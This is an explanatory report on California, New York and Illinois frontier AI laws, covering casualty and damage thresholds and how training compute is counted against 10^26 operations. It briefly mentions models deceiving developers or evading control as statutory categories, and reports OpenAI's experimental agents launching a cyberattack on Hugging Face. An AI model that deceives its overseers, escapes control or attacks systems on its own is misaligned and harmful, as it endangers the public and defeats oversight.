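# Death, damage and compute thresholds in US frontier AI laws

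## What the laws require and why they use numbers

Frontier AI laws are state statutes that impose safety duties on companies training the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025. Legislators had rare and very large disasters in mind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unsupervised. Terms like "most powerful" and "very large" are hard to enforce, so the statutes use thresholds, which are numbers that determine whether a duty or definition applies. A model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

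### The four statutes

California's legislature made the first attempt with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. It would have been the most demanding of the four. The bill's text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), centred on "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million, or harm of comparable gravity. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and build in a way to shut it down. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

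The maximum penalty depended on the cost of the compute used to train the model. The attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of that cost for a first violation that caused injury or property damage or put the public in imminent danger, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, not counting any damages.

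Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mostly requires disclosure. It contains no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing a risky model. Its requirements come in two tiers. A frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, must publish a short transparency report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident. These incidents include theft of a model that results in injury and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. A large frontier developer, one whose revenue (with its affiliates) passed $500 million the year before, must also publish and follow a framework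 explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, argues that the laws are right to start with disclosure because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

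Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In her memorandum on the original bill, quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She made this criticism even though the original bill set numerical thresholds, applying to models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

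The amendment replaced much of the text with California's. The version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still has some differences, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Large frontier developers must also register with that office, which can charge them $1,000 for each day they fail to file. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

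Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the law's main novelty as a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The other duties closely follow California's. Registration and whistleblower protection take effect in 2027, and the framework and audit requirements in 2028 (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

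The attorney general of the state brings the lawsuits under all four.

| Law | Status | Where incident reports go, and how fast | Highest civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Attorney general, 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | $1 million per violation |
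| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all three enacted laws, including the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the million-dollar penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause does not cover it. A company that only uses or builds on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer.

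Many of the requirements also depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The framework is a plan for managing catastrophic risks, the quarterly summaries report assessments of them, and the ban on misleading statements mainly concerns what a developer tells the public about them. Without the definition, comparatively little would remain beyond the basic items in a transparency report, such as the release date and the languages a model supports, and reports of a few kinds of incident.

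### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Lawmakers have a constitutional reason to define terms clearly. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts have long held that a law can violate it by being too unclear to follow, a defect lawyers call vagueness.

The doctrine aims to give people fair notice of what the law forbids or requires, and to limit arbitrary enforcement. If a law has no discernible line, police, prosecutors and judges can draw their own, and draw it differently for people they dislike. If a state required safety reports for any "dangerously powerful" AI model, for example, a company planning a training run could not tell whether it needed to file one. An attorney general could also pursue a company that had fallen out of favour and ignore a competitor with a very similar model. A threshold of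 10^26 operations helps with both problems, because the company can calculate its compute before training starts and the attorney general has to apply the same figure to everyone.

California's SB 53 includes aims close to these. It requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and recommend changes. The department must consider whether developers can know before training begins that the law will cover them, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Courts don't have to apply these policy goals as a test of validity, but the goals explain the preference for things that can be counted.

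A law can be clear enough without numbers. Courts regularly apply the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases, although it contains no figure. An earlier version of SB 1047 required developers to give "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the legislature changed this to reasonable care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the new wording probably demanded less rigour but brought more legal certainty, because it has hundreds of years of precedent behind it. Precedent can give a phrase a fairly definite meaning, but new phrases about AI have none, and a number is the quickest substitute.

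### Rules and standards

Legal writers call a speed limit of 65 miles per hour a rule, and an instruction to "drive reasonably" a standard. With a rule, the legislature decides in advance what is illegal, and the officer only has to measure the driver's speed. A standard requires someone to judge afterwards whether the driving was reasonable, given conditions such as fog and traffic. Drivers can plan around the speed limit, but it doesn't suit all conditions. It prohibits driving 70 on an empty, dry highway and allows driving 60 on ice.

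In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill left out smaller, specialised models that might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones or more so. He also objected that it imposed strict requirements on even the basic functions of large systems. He wanted the law to consider whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data.

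Those criteria may well indicate danger better than a count of operations does. But they are also standards, or close to it, because someone has to decide what counts as a high-risk setting. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly know before training where every customer will use it.

SB 53 used the same 10^26 compute threshold, and this time Newsom signed. In the act's findings, the legislature conceded the first half of his objection, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may call for further legislation. The second half was somewhat weaker against SB 53 because the duties were lighter. If a law covers a harmless model by mistake, an unnecessary transparency report burdens the developer much less than a year of audits and a possible bar on release.

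California can also rely on laws that set general standards instead of numbers. In November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI over a cyberattack that the company's experimental AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had launched in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Neither of those older laws sets a casualty or compute threshold, so the state can act under them without showing that anyone died. The drawback is that a company may not learn exactly what these laws prohibit until a court rules.

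The frontier AI laws mix rules and standards. The figure of 50 people is a rule, but the definition that contains it also uses standards such as "foreseeable", "material" and "serious".

### What 10^26 operations means

An AI model of this kind consists largely of weights, an enormous set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs text or other data through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this a vast number of times. Each step is simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Training compute is the total number of these arithmetic operations, not the number per second. Engineers usually give it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations on numbers with a decimal point, but the statutes also count operations on whole numbers.

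10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one sum every second without stopping, they would need about 400 million years to get there. A single high-end AI chip of 2023, rated at roughly 10^15 operations per second, would need some 3,200 years. Developers manage it by running very many chips at once. SB 1047 had a separate set of duties for operators of large computing clusters, which it defined as those with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 such chips. The division is easy:

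10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical speed. At 40 percent of it, the same job takes about a month.

Compute appeals to legislators because a developer has to plan and pay for it before training starts, and more of it has tended to produce more capable models. But compute measures the effort put into training, and that effort gets cheaper. The drafters of SB 1047 began with compute alone, then added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million because, as Brookings explained, falling prices would otherwise have brought smaller companies under the bill. A run of exactly 10^26 operations costs $100 million when one dollar buys 10^18 operations. At any lower price, the bill would not have covered that run. The three enacted laws have no cost test and use the developer's revenue to determine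 which companies carry the heavier duties.

### Which companies and which risks

Compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies have duties under these laws. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and had $200 million in revenue last year is a frontier developer, so it must publish transparency reports and report incidents. With revenue of $2 billion, it would be a large frontier developer. It would then also have to give the state a framework and would be subject to the million-dollar penalties. A far richer company whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations has no duties under any of the three laws, however dangerous that model may be.

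The death and damage thresholds determine which risks those companies must plan for and describe truthfully. They are much harder to apply than the compute and revenue thresholds, because a developer can find its compute and revenue in its own records but has to estimate the casualties of an attack that has not happened. Most of the duties apply before any harm occurs, so the developer must judge in advance whether a given misuse of its model might kill 60 people or only 40. Its framework must address the first case but may leave out the second.

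## Reading the definitions part by part

A developer that expects an attack to kill 60 people still has to check the rest of the definition before it can call the attack a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines the term in one sentence of more than a hundred words, and the casualty figure is only one of five elements. In the copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, they come in this order:

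1. There is a foreseeable and material risk, so a far-fetched or trivial possibility doesn't count.
2. The developer's work on the model (developing, storing, using or deploying it) will "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase the act leaves undefined.
3. The harm is large enough: either more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident, so a developer doesn't add up unrelated accidents.
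5. In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

### Why size alone is not enough

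An incident has to meet only one of the two measures of size. One that seriously injures 51 people is large enough even if it damages no property, and so is one that destroys $1.1 billion of property without hurting anyone. But the definition also requires one of the three kinds of conduct.

Suppose a chatbot gives a refinery's engineers wrong advice about a valve, and the explosion kills 80 people. That is a single incident and large enough, but bad engineering advice isn't on the list of conduct, so the definition doesn't cover it. Suppose instead that an AI agent working unsupervised steals $40 million from a bank. Theft is on the list, but the loss is far below the $1 billion threshold. If the same agent attacked a hospital network and 70 patients died, the incident would meet both the size and conduct requirements.

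The condition about human oversight excludes cyberattacks that people direct, even if a model helped. If criminals had a model write their malware, then picked the target and launched the attack themselves, the cyberattack item wouldn't apply, even if they did $3 billion of damage. The weapons item has no such condition, so a model's expert-level help in making a nerve agent would count even if terrorists supervised every step.

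A less likely reading is that the requirement of a single incident involving the listed conduct applies only to the $1 billion figure, because it comes straight after that figure and courts sometimes apply a closing phrase only to the item just before it. Any 51 deaths would then be enough, whatever the model had done. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, points against this reading. It lists the casualty and dollar figures separately and then explains that "such harm" must arise from a single incident involving the listed conduct. California courts consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous. This reading would also produce odd results, since 51 unconnected deaths over several years could amount to one catastrophic risk.

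### What the definition leaves out

SB 53 excludes three kinds of risk even when all five elements are present.

A risk doesn't count if it comes from information already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). If a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the developer can point to the textbook. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model combines public facts from forty papers into one working procedure, because the procedure itself arguably wasn't public. The committee had this difference in mind when it explained why frontier models deserve special treatment. It said a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a model can combine that information and guide the person through making such a pathogen.

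The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which presumably includes a military cyber operation that uses a frontier model. The last of the three exclusions is for harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution.

Under a separate section of the act, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage. If a company's shares lost $5 billion in value after a cyberattack, that loss alone would not bring the attack over the threshold.

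### The older definitions compared

The New York State Senate's text confirms that the amended RAISE Act uses the same definition as SB 53, including the exclusions and the rule about equity. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* also treats the two states' definitions as the same. The Illinois General Assembly kept all five of SB 53's elements and its three exclusions, and DWT calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

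The earlier definitions were quite different. In the table, SB 1047 is the version that Newsom vetoed, from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the original RAISE Act is from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act before amendment | SB 53, and RAISE Act after amendment |
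|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Likelihood | Not in the definition | Not in the definition | Foreseeable and material |
| Causal link | Caused or materially enabled | Caused or materially enabled | Materially contribute |
| People | "Mass casualties", no number | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | More than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million, adjusted for inflation; no dollar test for weapons | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
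| Events | A series of cyberattacks can count together | No limit | Single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | The same | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as a crime (next row) | Any, with no meaningful human oversight |
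| Crimes | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human oversight | The same crimes, with no meaningful human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Not listed | Not listed | Evading developer or user |
| Catch-all | Other grave harms of comparable severity | None | None |
| Exclusions | Public information; other software; harm that the developer's work didn't cause or enable | Another person's acts, unless the developer could have foreseen and prevented them | Public information; lawful federal activity; other software; loss of equity value |

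SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm", which refers to an outcome, so they addressed likelihood in a separate duty not to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. SB 53 includes likelihood in the definition itself, because its term, "catastrophic risk", refers to the chance that an outcome will happen.

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in some respects. SB 1047's weapons item required mass casualties, so it would not have covered a radiological bomb that injured nobody but contaminated a business district that cost $5 billion to clean up. The incident would have had to qualify under another item, such as the catch-all. Under SB 53, the dollar threshold applies to weapons as well.

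SB 53 is narrower in other places. Suppose a model running industrial equipment without supervision deliberately started a fire that destroyed $2 billion of empty warehouses. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have covered the fire because arson is a crime of intent. SB 53 lists only four crimes besides cyberattacks, and arson isn't one of them. The developer would have to treat the fire as a catastrophic risk only if another item applied, for example because the model had evaded its user's control.

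The exclusion for public information also changed. SB 1047 excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model". Covered models were very large, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller chatbot that gave the same answer. SB 53 removes that defence by ruling out every foundation model as a source. But it also drops the reference to an ordinary person, which may help a developer whose only public source is an obscure technical archive.

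### How the figures changed

SB 1047 never had a casualty figure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the bill as it stood that March, when its central term was "hazardous capability". This meant the ability to enable a weapon causing mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or through autonomous criminal conduct. The two categories with a dollar figure didn't mention casualties, so a cyberattack that killed hundreds of people but caused less than $500 million of damage would have counted only under the catch-all for comparably severe threats.

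LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) lists ten amendments to the bill between 20 March and 22 August. In the final text, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes could also qualify by causing mass casualties instead of $500 million in damage. The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyber-offensive capabilities but don't explain the $500 million figure.

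SB 53 added a numerical casualty threshold and doubled the damage threshold. Its text of 8 July 2025 required death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The original RAISE Act used the same unusual phrase and nearly the same figures, so one bill's drafters probably borrowed from the other's. By 5 September, SB 53 had lowered its casualty threshold to more than 50 people.

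This made the definition wider, but other changes made it narrower, and some of them may matter more:

- In July, the harm could arise from a single incident, scheme or course of conduct. By September, only a single incident counted.
- In July, it was enough for a model to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. By September, the model had to carry out the attack itself without meaningful human oversight.
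- In July, the list of crimes included any serious or violent felony, which in California includes arson. By September, murder and assault had replaced that phrase.
- In July, the crimes had to involve limited human intervention. By September, there had to be no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision.

If a group used a model to make a chemical weapon and killed 12 people in each of ten linked attacks over a year, the July text would cover the attacks, because a course of conduct that kills 120 people passes the threshold of 100. The September text would cover them only if a court were willing to call ten attacks over a year a single incident. If the group instead killed 60 people in one attack, the September text would cover it but the July text would not.

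The legislative record contains a reason for a high threshold, but not for these particular figures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July that the threshold would capture only "the most dire situations", a reason that would equally support a threshold of 50, 100 or 500 people.

The committee's September analysis gives no reason for the reduction to 50. It lists changes legislators had made to narrow the bill and meet opponents' concerns, such as raising the revenue threshold and lowering penalties. The lower casualty figure isn't on the list and wouldn't fit there, because it widened the bill. The analysis contains no evidence that supporters got the lower number in return for the narrower wording about incidents and conduct.

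New York's change is easier to explain. The New York State Senate's first print of the RAISE Act already had thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, though it referred to "limited" human intervention where the later version had "no meaningful" intervention. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendment brought in "more than 50" along with the rest of California's definition. Illinois also adopted the figure, giving three states a casualty threshold that goes back to an unexplained change in one bill in the summer of 2025.

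### Was SB 1047 vague?

In 2024, critics of SB 1047 called it vague, and its defenders answered that it applied only to specific and extreme harms. The text supports the defenders on several points. The final bill named four types of weapon. It covered cyberattacks only on critical infrastructure, which it defined, and it required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. For other conduct, it referred to Penal Code crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and prosecutors and courts have long experience with those.

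But the critics were right that the bill didn't define "mass casualties", although it defined 15 other terms, including "model weight" and "person". Emergency planners often use the phrase for any event that overwhelms local hospitals, which might mean 15 patients in a rural county and several hundred in Los Angeles. A developer deciding whether it could release a model would have had to choose a number itself, without knowing whether the attorney general would agree.

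The catch-all is even harder to defend as specific. It covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity to the listed ones. Only the severity had to be comparable, so the harm could be of a different kind. For deaths and injuries, the comparison was to mass casualties, which the bill didn't define. The defenders' list of specific harms was accurate, but the bill covered other harms too.

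The complaint that the bill was vague was better founded in April than in September. The March text required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or "may come close to possessing" one. That requirement was far more open-ended than the final duty to take reasonable care.

SB 53 contains neither "mass casualties" nor the catch-all, but the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected to the "inherently subjective nature" of some remaining terms. In a letter quoted in the committee's September analysis, they asked for a "brightline threshold". They were objecting to the whistleblower protection, which applies when an employee reports that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The figure of 50 people is a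 clear threshold, but an employee still has to judge how substantial the danger is.

### A second definition for whistleblowers

SB 53's whistleblower protections, which are in California's Labor Code, have their own definition of catastrophic risk. It repeats the five elements and the exclusions but replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" throughout. Foundation models have no compute threshold, so this definition covers more models than the other one in SB 53.

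Suppose a company has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and a smaller one with 10^25. The smaller model specialises in biology but is still general enough to be a foundation model. An engineer believes it could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's published framework doesn't have to cover the smaller model, because it is below the compute threshold. But the law can still protect the engineer from retaliation for reporting the danger to the attorney general.

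The chapter protects an employee only if the employer is a frontier developer, so the engineer would have no protection under it at a company that had trained only the smaller model. The employee's job must also involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

The difference probably comes from the drafting history. SB 53's July text referred to foundation models throughout. The committee's September analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold as one of the changes that narrowed the bill, but the Labor Code definition doesn't include that exclusion. The difference may have been deliberate, since an employee who sees a danger in a smaller model needs protection as much as any other, but the analysis doesn't mention it.

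### Common misreadings

Several summaries of these laws get the definition wrong, so it is safer to check them against the statutes. The most common error is an out-of-date figure. In July 2026, more than three months after Hochul signed the amendment, Levi and colleagues still wrote that New York had a 100-person threshold and required more than $100 million in compute costs. Both figures came from the version that the amendment replaced. A developer that followed this summary could leave an attack that could kill 70 people out of its New York framework, although the act requires the framework to cover it.

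Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* gives the original New York threshold as serious harm to 100 million people, but the bill's figure was 100 people. A threshold of 100 million would have required a disaster that killed or seriously injured more than a quarter of the US population, so in practice only the alternative test of $1 billion in damage would have mattered.

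Official summaries can be misleading. The Assembly committee's September synopsis describes catastrophic risks as those that would result in "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage". This omits serious injuries, so an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would seem to fall below the casualty threshold when it actually meets it. The synopsis also uses the new wording of the dollar test in one place and the July wording, about "rights in money or property", in another.

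Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) misstates how the parts of the definition fit together. It lists the casualty and dollar figures, help with weapons, conduct without meaningful human oversight and evasion of control in a single series joined by "or". It also omits the requirement that the unsupervised conduct be a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes. Taken literally, this means an AI agent would be a catastrophic risk if it booked a hotel room while its user was asleep. Under the Illinois act, the agent would have to commit a cyberattack or a listed crime, and the resulting incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

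## Counting a model's training compute

An incident can meet the definition of catastrophic risk only if it involves a frontier model, so a developer has to know the model's training compute before applying the casualty and damage thresholds. A rough estimate is enough for a model far below or far above 10^26 operations. Close to that number, whether the model qualifies can depend on how the developer counts operations and which ones it includes.

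SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires a model's training compute total to include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ...". Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Reinforcement learning scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights to raise those scores. The act doesn't specify a method for calculating the total or a margin of error.

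Two documents give more detail, though neither is binding in the United States. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute under the EU's AI Act, whose heavier duties generally begin above 10^25 operations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

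### Counting from the design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (another name for a weight): one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards to find how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. That gives a simple formula:

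training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

At 9.6 × 10^25 operations, the model is 4 percent below the threshold. If the developer then uses 5 percent more compute for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

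Training after the initial run can use well over five percent of a model's compute. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of its R1 model's training compute after the initial run. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, puts the initial run at 90 to 99 percent of the total when the EU drafted its AI Act. A developer that counts only the initial run is now more likely to misjudge whether its model crosses a threshold.

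The formula also leaves out some arithmetic, mainly in the part of the model that relates each token to the others in a passage. Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model, and got 3.8 × 10^25 and 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of about 6 percent. Llama 3.1 405B is far below the threshold either way, but a similar correction would push the 400-billion-parameter model over it even without reinforcement learning. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, but SB 53 has no such allowance.

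The factor of 6 also depends on a convention for counting operations. Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which some sources count as a single operation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of AI models, counts it as two, to match how chip makers rate their products. SB 53 doesn't define an operation. Counting the step as one would halve the example to 4.8 × 10^25, but a developer would have trouble defending a count that doesn't match its own chips' ratings.

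### Counting from the hardware

A developer can instead start from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish.

Take 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 60 days, or 5,184,000 seconds. At 40 percent utilisation:

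50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations

At 35 percent utilisation, the same chips perform about 0.91 × 10^26 operations in the same 60 days, too few for the model to count as a frontier model. The run reaches the 10^26 threshold at 38.6 percent. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, so a developer planning this run couldn't tell from the size of its cluster alone whether SB 53 would apply.

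The two methods can give different results, and SB 53 has no rule for choosing between them. Erben and colleagues looked at 23 models with enough published detail for both methods and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose taking the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two figures. If the estimate from the model's design is 8 × 10^25 and the estimate from the hardware is 1.12 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 9.5 × 10^25, which is under the 10^26 threshold.

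The European Commission lets developers choose any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30 percent and document their assumptions. It expects them to estimate the total before the main training run and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. A 30 percent margin around 9.6 × 10^25 runs from 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26, so using the European tolerance in California wouldn't settle whether a model with that estimate had crossed the state's threshold.

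The better method depends partly on who is counting. The Frontier Model Forum considers the design formula more precise and often preferable, and developers have the details needed to use it. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it doesn't require companies to reveal a model's design and it covers every training technique, including those the formula doesn't fit.

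### Which operations count

To use either method, a developer must know what to include. SB 53 gives little guidance on this, and its list of what the total "shall include" may not be complete. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027. When it invited public comments, it repeated the law's wording and gave no rules for counting.

| Kind of compute | SB 53 | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
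|---|---|---|---|
| Low-precision arithmetic | Integer and floating-point operations both count; no rule on precision | Counts equally | Counts equally |
| Recomputed steps | No rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Parameters that a token doesn't use | No rule, but they involve no operations | No specific rule; count the operations in each pass | No specific rule |
| Abandoned runs | No rule | Excluded if they contributed only lessons for the researchers | Excluded |
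| Generating synthetic data | No rule | Included, unless the data is publicly accessible | No rule |
| Merged models | No rule | Included for every model in the merger | Included if the developer trains the combined model further |
| Later changes | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" | Further development by the same company that adds to the model's capabilities | No test of materiality; report only the best variant in a set period, such as six months |

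### Precision, recomputation and unused parameters

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but each halving lets a chip do roughly twice as many operations per second. SB 53 sets no minimum precision, so an 8-bit multiplication appears to count as much as a 32-bit one. If the 50,000 chips in the example each reach 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, they need 58 days at 40 percent utilisation to reach the threshold, or 29 days with 8-bit numbers.

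Counting operations equally, whatever their precision, makes sense if the aim is to measure what went into the model. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Their estimate for BitNet, a design that replaces multiplications with much simpler arithmetic, is less convincing. They suggest that the factor of 6 could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model, which would cut the 400-billion-parameter example to about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. But they derive 0.16 from the energy that each kind of arithmetic uses, whereas the statute counts operations. Removing every multiplication would still leave the additions, so the count would probably fall by closer to half.

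Recomputation alone can push a model over the 10^26 threshold. The backward step of training needs intermediate results from the forward step. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward step adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the factor from 6 to 8 and the example's total from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.28 × 10^26 operations.

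The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable. That is a good reason, but SB 53 covers a model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and recomputation uses computing power in training. A developer that excludes it is relying on industry practice, not the act's wording. The developer should also check how its engineers measure utilisation, because a rate based on tokens processed leaves recomputation out, while one based on all the operations the chips performed includes it.

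The act's wording is more helpful for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sections. Suppose such a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for any one token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^26 operations with all the parameters and 2.4 × 10^25 with only the active ones. The lower figure is right because SB 53 counts operations, and a parameter adds none for tokens that don't use it. Erben and colleagues also count only active parameters. The European Commission reaches the same result by a different method. It limits its version of the short formula to some models that use all their parameters, and otherwise multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each.

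### Abandoned runs and synthetic data

Developers train many experimental models that they never release. SB 53 refers to the original training run of a particular model, which suggests that separate experiments don't count towards that model's total. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum also leave them out of the count.

Compute is harder to count when a training run goes wrong partway through. Suppose a developer has done 6 × 10^25 operations when the model's error starts to climb. It goes back to a copy saved at 5 × 10^25, changes a setting and continues until that version has had 9.5 × 10^25. The chips have done 1.05 × 10^26 operations, but the 10^25 that were abandoned contributed nothing to the finished weights. Under both sets of guidance, the count would probably be 9.5 × 10^25. Under SB 53, the state could argue that all 1.05 × 10^26 operations were computing for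 the original training run. Hardware failures matter much less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during Llama 3's training lowered utilisation by only about 1 percent.

The sharpest disagreement is over synthetic data, which is text that an AI model generates for use in training. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, even for rejected samples, so if a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. It excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other text on the internet. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the compute for synthetic data that other models could reuse, although they acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals mention synthetic data generation.

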